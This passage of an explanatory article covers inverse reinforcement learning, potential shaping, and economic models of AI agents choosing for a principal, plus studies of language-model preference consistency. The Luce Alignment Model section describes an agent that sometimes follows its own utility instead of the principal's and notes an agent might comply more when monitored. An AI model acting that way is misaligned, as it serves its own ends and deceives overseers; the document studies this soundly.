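This change is called potential shaping, and Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Conversely, any choice of potentials leaves the policy unchanged. The chooser gains Φ(s) in the current state and loses the discounted potential of the next state, but she regains that potential when she arrives. Over a whole course of action, the potentials cancel except for that of the starting state, which her actions can't affect. So with known dynamics and discounting, softmax behaviour identifies rewards up to potential shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

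As with single choices, the scale of the rewards also depends on how much noise the observer assumes.

### A free lunch or a green card

On her first day in a new job, the principal can collect a canteen card at desk a or desk b. Desk a gives her a free lunch, worth 1 to her, and a green card. Desk b gives her a blue card and no lunch. The cards work equally well, and she keeps hers for ever. Having a green card is state 1 and having a blue one is state 2. Both states are absorbing (she never leaves them). With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of a and b are 1 and 0, so under the softmax rule she picks desk a with probability 73%.

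If the start has a potential of 0, the green card 2 and the blue card 0, the reward at desk a becomes 1 + 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the reward for each day with a green card becomes 0 + 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Receiving 0.2 every day from tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8 today, so the value of desk a is still −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going to desk a | 1 | −0.8 |
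| Going to desk b | 0 | 0 |
| Each day with a green card | 0 | 0.2 |
| Each day with a blue card | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a and b | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Value of a and b if the desks swap cards | 1 and 0 | −0.8 and 1.8 |

The shaped reward describes someone who dislikes desk a but puts up with it because she enjoys having a green card. The assistant can't distinguish her from someone who wants the free lunch. But if the desks swap cards, the person who wants the lunch still goes to desk a 73% of the time, compared with only 7% for the person who wants the green card.

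The shaped reward changes the prediction because it attaches the −0.8 to desk a, whichever card she gets there. Suppose the reward instead depended on the card as well, with 1.8 subtracted whenever she collects a green one. After the swap, desk a would give a reward of 1 and desk b a reward of −1.8. The green card would exactly offset the −1.8, so she would still favour a. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves optimal behaviour under any dynamics. But an assistant that has only seen desk a hand out green cards can't tell whether the −0.8 belongs to the desk or to the card.

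### Predictions that do not depend on the potential

Shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every policy from a given start, so it doesn't affect the difference between two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this to compare policies without identifying the reward. It treats ln π(a|s) as the reward, which amounts to setting every V to zero in the formula. At the desks this gives −0.31 for a and −1.31 for b, which differ by 1, as they should.

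All the rewards that fit the observed choices also give the same predictions in some new situations. If a road closes, drivers have fewer choices, but the remaining roads still lead to the same places, so these rewards all predict the same new routes. Their predictions also match when a toll is added, if we know how much it reduces the reward. But changing where an action leads makes their predictions differ.

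Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict the effects of a toll or a closure, because drivers who change route cause congestion for others. A flexible reward function may also have absorbed errors in the data or the effect of drivers not knowing about some roads. Recommending routes on the existing network is less demanding. Rawat and Rust describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips in which recommendations from a learned reward improved route quality by 16–24%.

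### How much different kinds of data leave open

A principal who always does what is best for her reveals less about her values than one who chooses by softmax. If she always goes to desk a, its value is at least as high as desk b's, but the difference could be 0.01 or 100. If she chooses by softmax and goes to desk a 73% of the time, the difference is 1, in units of the noise.

Lazzati and Metelli list the reward functions that fit several kinds of data:

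| What the observer knows | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| Her policy is optimal | Those under which no policy has a higher expected total |
| Her policy is at most t below the optimum | Those under which no policy beats hers by more than t |
| Her policy is softmax | Those that produce exactly this policy |
| She likes one sequence of events at least as much as another | Those that give the first sequence at least as high a total |
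| How often she picks one sequence over another, under the logit rule | Those that give the right difference between the totals |

In 2022, Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classified data sources by which changes to a reward function leave the data the same. Potential shaping does not change softmax behaviour. If rewards also depend on where an action leads, moving reward between the possible results of one action does not change softmax behaviour either, as long as the average stays the same. It can change logit comparisons of complete sequences, because the person judging a sequence sees which result occurred. More changes leave optimal behaviour the same than leave softmax behaviour the same, including multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.

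They compared these undetectable changes with the changes that matter for a task. Data are good enough for a task if none of the undetectable changes affect it. The record of the principal's desk choice is therefore good enough for choosing her a desk under the current arrangement, but not after the cards have been swapped.

### Assumptions that settle the potential

Economists usually settle the potential by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. If its reward is zero, the formula becomes

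V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − ln π(anchor|s),

where s′ is now the state that follows the anchor action. This gives one equation for each unknown value, and the equations have exactly one solution. Suppose the assistant knows that going to desk b is worth nothing, and neither is having either card. Then V is 0 for both cards and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 at the start, and the reward at desk a comes out as 1.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because, whichever action we use as the anchor, every softmax policy has a reward function that fits it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor leads to wrong predictions when the dynamics change. Both descriptions are correct. If the assistant wrongly assumed that having a green card was worth 0.2 a day, the reward at desk a would come out as −0.8, which would fit her choice perfectly but give the wrong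 prediction for the swap. The assumption is more credible when the anchor is an action like giving up. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing from the story then or later.

Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Potential shaping then has to change the reward of every action in a state by the same amount, so the expected potential of the next state can't depend on the action. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials meet this condition, which requires actions to lead to sufficiently different states. In the desk example, the reward isn't identified up to a constant, because the start can have any potential as long as the two cards have equal potentials. Equal potentials don't change the difference in reward between the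 cards, so the assistant can still infer it and would conclude that a green card is worth 0.11 more per day than a blue one. This would be a mistake if she only wanted the free lunch, but the assumption rules out any reward for going to a particular desk.

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine built the assumption into a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot developed a new gait using the learned reward, while a standard imitation method failed completely. Kang points out that the theory behind the method also requires each action to have only one possible result in a given state, the states to be suitably connected and the training to reach an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the potential may again be undetermined.

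### Watching the same person in several environments

The assistant could also settle the question by watching what she does after the desks swap cards. This is like offering her a new menu, because different dynamics make different courses of action available to her. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if an experimenter can choose the environments, even strictly optimal behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues showed that observing softmax behaviour in two sufficiently different environments typically identifies the reward up to a constant, even when it also depends on the action.

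Each environment gives its own formula for the same reward function. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations for the unknown values, of which there are n in each environment. Let T¹ₐ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when she takes action a in the first environment, and T²ₐ the same for the second. Let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the two matrices

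I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ

side by side, and stack the resulting blocks for all actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this large matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach 2n, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes her behaviour.

There are three states at the desks, so the rank would have to be 5, but with the original and swapped cards it is only 4. The two environments together do show that the principal wants the lunch rather than the green card, because the potentials of the cards now have to be equal. But she leaves the start immediately and never returns, so the assistant can't tell how pleasant her first day is compared with later ones. A third environment could settle this, for example one where desk a gives her the lunch but has run out of cards, so she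 has to come back the next day.

Observing choices under a different discount factor can help distinguish rewards, just as observing them under different dynamics can. Suppose the principal expects to leave the job soon, so she cares less about the future and her discount factor falls to 0.5. If she wants the lunch, desk a is still worth 1. If she dislikes the desk and wants the green card, desk a is now worth −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and she will usually go to desk b. Rolland and colleagues prove that two known discount factors identify a reward that depends on states and actions under exactly the same condition on the dynamics that lets one discount factor identify a reward that depends only on states.

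A deadline can also help if the reward function stays the same over time. Suppose all cards expire on a known date. Someone who wants the lunch will favour desk a however late she registers, but someone who wants the green card will favour desk b once there are five or fewer days left to use it. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which behaviour before a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. When each action has only one possible result, the reward can be identified this way if she can stay where she starts, can reach every state from there within some number of steps, and has at least one more step than that before the deadline.

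If part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully. If the principal enjoys every sunny day whatever she does, her choices can't reveal it. This gap does no harm as long as she can't influence the weather. In a simulation by Rolland and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid while a random wind pushed it. Observing the agent under more than four wind distributions added nothing. The recovered reward was still not the true one, but it led to the best policy under a wind distribution that they had not used. They prove more generally that if watching the principal in a new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further, every reward in the set leads to the best policy there.

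These tests assume that the observer knows the dynamics. A small error in estimated probabilities can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter test that allows for such errors. If the two environments are nearly the same, the equations may have a unique solution that is too sensitive to errors to be useful. The tests also assume that the person's reward function stays the same. If the principal came to like green cards between the two observations, the assistant might find no reward that fits both, or find a wrong one.

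### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When the assistant can't collect more data, it has to act on a set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action with the best worst-case result, and they measure how bad that result is. Suppose the desks have swapped cards and the assistant considers only the two rewards in the table. Sending her to desk a loses 2.6 if she wants the green card, and sending her to desk b loses 1 if she wants the lunch. Desk b is the cautious choice because its worst-case loss is smaller. If the assistant can randomise, it can reduce the worst-case expected loss to 0.72 by choosing desk b with probability 72%.

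The answer depends heavily on which rewards the assistant considers. The possible loss from desk a grows without limit as the green card's potential increases. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the number of steps is finite. Their measure is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the data are good enough, because an ambiguity that could cause the principal only a small loss may not be worth resolving.

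Others select a single reward by assuming that it is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that can change from one step to the next, which creates even more ambiguity. If the value of a green card can change daily, someone who wants the card can behave just like someone who wants the lunch, right up to the deadline. Shehab and colleagues look for the fitting reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeps the reward constant for as long as it still fits the behaviour, and provably finds the smallest number of changes. They also look for rewards made up of as few features as possible. This requires minimising the rank of a matrix, which they do approximately by solving an easier problem.

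Simplicity doesn't always pick out one reward. If the original choice of desk is all there is to explain, a reward of 1 for lunch is as simple as a reward of 0.11 a day for a green card, since each needs only one non-zero number. Knowing which features matter narrows down the reward more. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest, and two environments left its reward function far from identified. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments were enough to identify the weights exactly.

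The assistant also has to estimate the reward from a limited number of demonstrations. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of demonstrations. So does a measure of the gap between the learned behaviour and the best imitation that these features allow. Earlier guarantees for imitation fell only in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations now reduce the bound to a hundredth instead of a tenth. When the results of actions are certain and the model is correct, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. However, the error in the weights is measured in a way that leaves out differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour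 in the observed environment, so it can fall to zero while the assistant still doesn't know whether the principal went to desk a for the lunch or the card.

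## When an AI agent chooses for the principal

Suppose the principal lets an AI agent order her lunch. If the agent always knows which dish an order will bring, it only needs her ranking of the dishes, from which it can find her favourite on each menu. If it has to take risks for her, for example by ordering from a canteen that may have run out of curry, it needs a cardinal utility function.

Suppose the principal and a colleague are sharing one dish, and the agent orders the dish with the highest total utility. To add the two people's utilities, the agent needs to put them on a common scale, which neither person's choices can supply.

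| Dish | Principal | Colleague | Total | Total if we double the colleague's utilities | Total if we halve them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lasagne | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent orders lasagne, soup or curry depending on the scale of the colleague's utilities, but all three scales predict the same choices for him, even among gambles. Giving everyone's worst dish 0 and best dish 1 is convenient, but it assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to everyone. An agent that serves only the principal has a similar problem when two utility functions fit her choices, because it has to weigh a loss under one against a loss under the other.

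### An agent with a utility function of its own

An agent may know what the principal wants and still not always act on it. Suleymanov studies this in the Luce Alignment Model. The principal chooses by the Luce rule with weights u, and the agent would choose by the same rule with its own weights v if it were acting for itself. On each occasion it follows her rule with probability α and its own otherwise, so it picks x from menu A with probability

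p(x, A) = α u(x)/Σ u(y) + (1 − α) v(x)/Σ v(y), where both sums are over all y in A.

Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. A fully compliant agent (α = 1) makes the same choices as an agent whose weights are proportional to the principal's. But if the compliant agent's tastes are very different from the principal's, a small drop in its compliance could harm her a great deal, whereas a small change in the aligned agent's tastes would do little harm at any level of compliance.

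Suppose there are three dishes x, y and z, with u = (6, 3, 1), v = (1, 3, 6) and α = 0.5.

| Choice | Her rule | The agent's own rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from {x, y} | 66.7% | 25% | 45.8% |
| y from {x, y} | 33.3% | 75% | 54.2% |
| x from {x, y, z} | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| y from {x, y, z} | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| z from {x, y, z} | 10% | 60% | 35% |

When the canteen adds z, the odds of x against y rise from 0.85 to 1.17. Either rule alone would keep the odds fixed, at 2 under hers and one third under the agent's own. They shift because the agent picks z 60% of the time when it follows its own rule, but only 10% of the time when it follows hers. Her rule therefore accounts for 69% of the orders for x or y, up from half.

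Neither rule alone would produce a shift, so any shift in this model reveals two utility functions. But not every comparison shows a shift, because the odds of x against z are even whether or not y is available.

If the assistant has also recorded the principal's own choice probabilities h, it can calculate α. For two menus S and T that both contain x and y, let

D = p(x, S) p(y, T) − p(y, S) p(x, T) and

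F = p(x, S) h(y, T) + h(x, S) p(y, T) − h(y, S) p(x, T) − p(y, S) h(x, T).

D is zero if the agent's odds are the same on both menus. Suleymanov proves that α = D/F whenever D is not zero. With S = {x, y, z} and T = {x, y}, this gives 0.0521/0.1042 = 0.5. The assistant can then subtract the principal's part from the agent's choice probabilities and work out v from what remains. Both u and v are unique up to a positive factor. If the agent's choices are the same as the principal's, only u is identified, because the agent may be fully compliant or fully aligned.

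The odds can also shift for reasons outside the model, such as when the canteen offers the same curry in a second bowl. The assistant can partly check for this by comparing the α it gets from each pair of dishes whose odds shift, because under the model these values should all be the same.

If the assistant sees only the agent's orders, it cannot tell which utility function belongs to whom, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every probability unchanged. Apart from this swap, Suleymanov shows that the agent's choices identify u, v and α for almost all values when there are at least four options and some odds shift. The method finds each option's weight by solving a cubic equation, which can have a false solution as well as the two true ones. In an example with α = 0.75, the false solution for one option implies that α is 0.41 or 0.59, and for another, 0.06 or 0.94. Only 0.75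 and 0.25, the value after the swap, fit all the options. The step that matches weights across options fails when α is one half.

The assistant can thus learn how much the two utility functions differ without knowing whether the agent follows the principal 75% or 25% of the time. A few of the principal's own choices would usually show which. Suleymanov also suggests comparing α between a monitored test and ordinary use, because an agent might comply more when observed.

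### When the agent misreads the menu

An agent can rank the dishes exactly as the principal does and still order the wrong one because it misunderstands what is on offer. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from a political science journal. In their model, the agent interprets each menu S as a menu I(S), which may omit available options or include unavailable ones. It then recommends the best option in I(S) according to a strict ranking. They assume interpretation is monotonic, meaning that if T contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S).

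Suppose the agent recommends y from S and x from a larger menu T that contains S. It considered y when it read S, so by monotonicity it also considered y when it read T. It recommended x instead, so it ranks x above y. Kops and Tsakas prove that the recommendations reveal only these comparisons and those that follow by transitivity.

Suppose the agent recommends curry whenever curry is available and lasagne otherwise, even when the canteen has only soup. This reveals that it ranks curry above lasagne, but soup could rank anywhere, because the agent may be reading "soup" as "lasagne". If the principal ranks curry first, lasagne second and soup last, she will find nothing wrong with its recommendations until the canteen has only soup. Kops and Tsakas suggest that training the agent to interpret menus correctly would be a step towards solving the problem. But if soup is the agent's favourite,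 correcting its reading would make it recommend soup whenever soup is available.

The agent's ranking is fully identified if its interpretation is doubly monotonic, which means that I(T) contains I(S) exactly when T contains S. Such an agent can only swap the labels of options. For example, it might rank the dishes as the principal does, but read curry as lasagne, lasagne as soup and soup as curry. Its recommendations from menus with a single option show how it reads each label.

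| Menu | How the agent reads it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, lasagne | Lasagne, soup | Lasagne |
| Lasagne, soup | Soup, curry | Curry |
| Curry, soup | Lasagne, curry | Curry |

She would have preferred curry from the first menu, and the second has none. To exclude such cases, Kops and Tsakas add idempotence, which requires that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing. Together with double monotonicity, this implies that the agent reads every menu correctly. Its recommendations then satisfy the weak axiom, and they match the principal's choices on every menu exactly when it ranks the options as she does.

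If we require only that the agent recommend something on the menu, we can't infer anything about its ranking from its recommendations. Without monotonicity, the agent may have considered only the option it recommended.

### Do language models have a utility function to recover?

Both models assume that the agent has stable preferences. Economists have begun to test whether this is true of language models, on which many AI agents run.

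In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A language model scores each possible next piece of text, and in this experiment it picked one at random, with probabilities given by the logit rule. For seven models with public weights, they could read the scores directly, so they did not have to infer utilities from choice frequencies or guess the distribution of the noise. For the other five, they relied mainly on repeated choices.

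All 12 models consistently favoured portfolios with both a higher return and a lower risk. Their choices were also mostly transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for several others. However, they often violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and measured how much the odds between those two changed. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model would score 0.122 if the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15 every time, and 0.920 if it changed them by about 17% every time.

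Most of the models also strongly favoured one position in the list when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by showing each pair in both orders. They argue that the bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are the same. But an agent that sees two nearly equal portfolios in only one order may choose between them by position.

These shifts make the Luce Alignment Model harder to apply to language models. The prompt didn't give the models a principal's preferences to follow, but their odds of choosing one option over another still depended on the menu. An assistant that saw the same shifts in a delegate's choices could wrongly conclude that the delegate was switching between the principal's utility function and its own.

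To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A higher β means more risk aversion. The estimates ran from about 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose the principal asks for one of two portfolios, with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, or a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. The lower estimate favours the first portfolio and the higher one the second. If she doesn't specify how much risk she wants, the answer depends on which company's model she uses.

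Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and report that its choices matched them closely. A developer can therefore give a model a particular attitude to risk, but still has to find out which attitude the principal wants.

### A test that allows many rankings

A language model might have several rankings and use a different one each time. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested whether any mixture of strict rankings could explain the choices of GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Under such a mixture, for example, adding an option to a menu never makes the model more likely to choose one of the others.

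The options were 18 Apple Watches, which can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways. Chang and colleagues used 8,807 menus, including every pair and every triple, and asked each model to choose from each menu 2,000 times. They listed the watches in a new random order each time to reduce the effect of position. Their algorithm finished the test in about two minutes per model, while existing methods had not finished after 24 hours.

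The test rejected every mixture of rankings for both models. The distance to the nearest mixture was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna's choices and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash's, a difference significant at the 10% level. With so much data, even small departures can lead to a rejection, so a ranking might still predict many of the choices well. But the result also rules out the Luce Alignment Model for these choices, whatever the values of u, v and α, because a mixture of two Luce rules is a mixture of rankings.

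### Training for consistency

Some earlier tests gave more favourable results. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 study in which Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong had GPT-3.5 spend budgets in problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. However, each problem had only two goods and the budgets were relatively few, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. A later study found that giving a model a professional role, such as economist, substantially increased violations. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but a 2026 study by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence.

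*Revealed Rationality* proposes using such tests in training. A developer would generate budget problems, record the model's answers and penalise the model if those answers have a low efficiency index. This requires no human feedback. By Afriat's theorem, if the answers satisfy GARP, no further test of the same answers can show that they are inconsistent with utility maximisation. The paper reports no experiments with this method.

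Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, point out that the penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, that the developer has to choose its weight, and that the efficiency index is sensitive to experimental design. They instead trained Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon, on data from 50,000 simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP. They then tested it on 154 people who had each made 50 investment choices, using the first 35 to predict later ones. Its errors were 31% smaller than those of the original Chronos-2 for the next choice, and 17–18% smaller over the next 5, 10 or 15.

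Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so simulated consistent behaviour can help predict people who are not fully consistent. But the model does not estimate a utility function, and the experiment does not test whether the model has one.

Consistency also doesn't show that an agent has the right utility function. *Revealed Rationality* acknowledges that a model could satisfy all the axioms of subjective expected utility with arbitrary beliefs and utilities. Consistency does make the agent easier to check. If the agent has a stable ranking, the assistant can learn it from a limited number of choices and compare it with the principal's. If it doesn't, the agent may order badly from new menus even if it ordered well from the ones the assistant tested.

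### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether an agent should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It criticises what it calls preferentist views, which hold that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, or the combined preferences of all its users.

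They argue that people depart from maximisation systematically, not just through random noise, and that a single number can't represent values a person can't weigh against each other. Preferences also depend on context and change over time, because people construct them from their reasons and values. Suppose the principal tells the agent on Monday to order salads all week, but asks for cake on Thursday. An agent told to satisfy her preferences still has to decide which request counts. Expected utility theory can't help, because it doesn't say which preferences are acceptable.

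Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate these standards. A good assistant might remind her of Monday's plan and then order the cake.

A defender of preferences can reply that a good assistant still has to know what the principal likes, so standards would limit how the agent uses her utility function without replacing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, since they allow for learning rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Ordering lunch is probably such a task, but their objection is stronger for an agent that also manages her work, money and friendships.

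Critics have also challenged their claim that rational agents can have incomplete preferences. Suppose the principal prefers curry to lasagne, but can't compare either with a packed lunch. The canteen has curry on 90% of days and lasagne on the rest. If the agent tosses a coin each day to choose between the canteen and a packed lunch, she gets curry 45% of the time, lasagne 5% and a packed lunch 50%. If it instead chooses the packed lunch on every lasagne day and on four ninths of curry days, she gets curry half the time and a packed lunch the other half. This is better for her, but the agent now behaves as if she ranked the packed lunch equal to curry and above lasagne. According to the critics, an agent that can plan ahead will therefore act as if its preferences were complete.

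One answer is that the agent could just as well have adopted a different plan, such as always going to the canteen, since the principal's preferences favour neither. Someone who saw only the agent's orders would infer a complete ranking that the principal doesn't have. An agent that knows her preferences are incomplete has a reason to ask her before settling on a plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer that an agent serving several people follow standards those people agree on, rather than add up their preferences. The principal and her colleague could agree to take turns choosing the shared dish, and the agent could follow that rule without putting their utilities on a common scale. But if the colleague says he should choose more often because lunch matters much more to him than to her, their choices can't show whether he is right.
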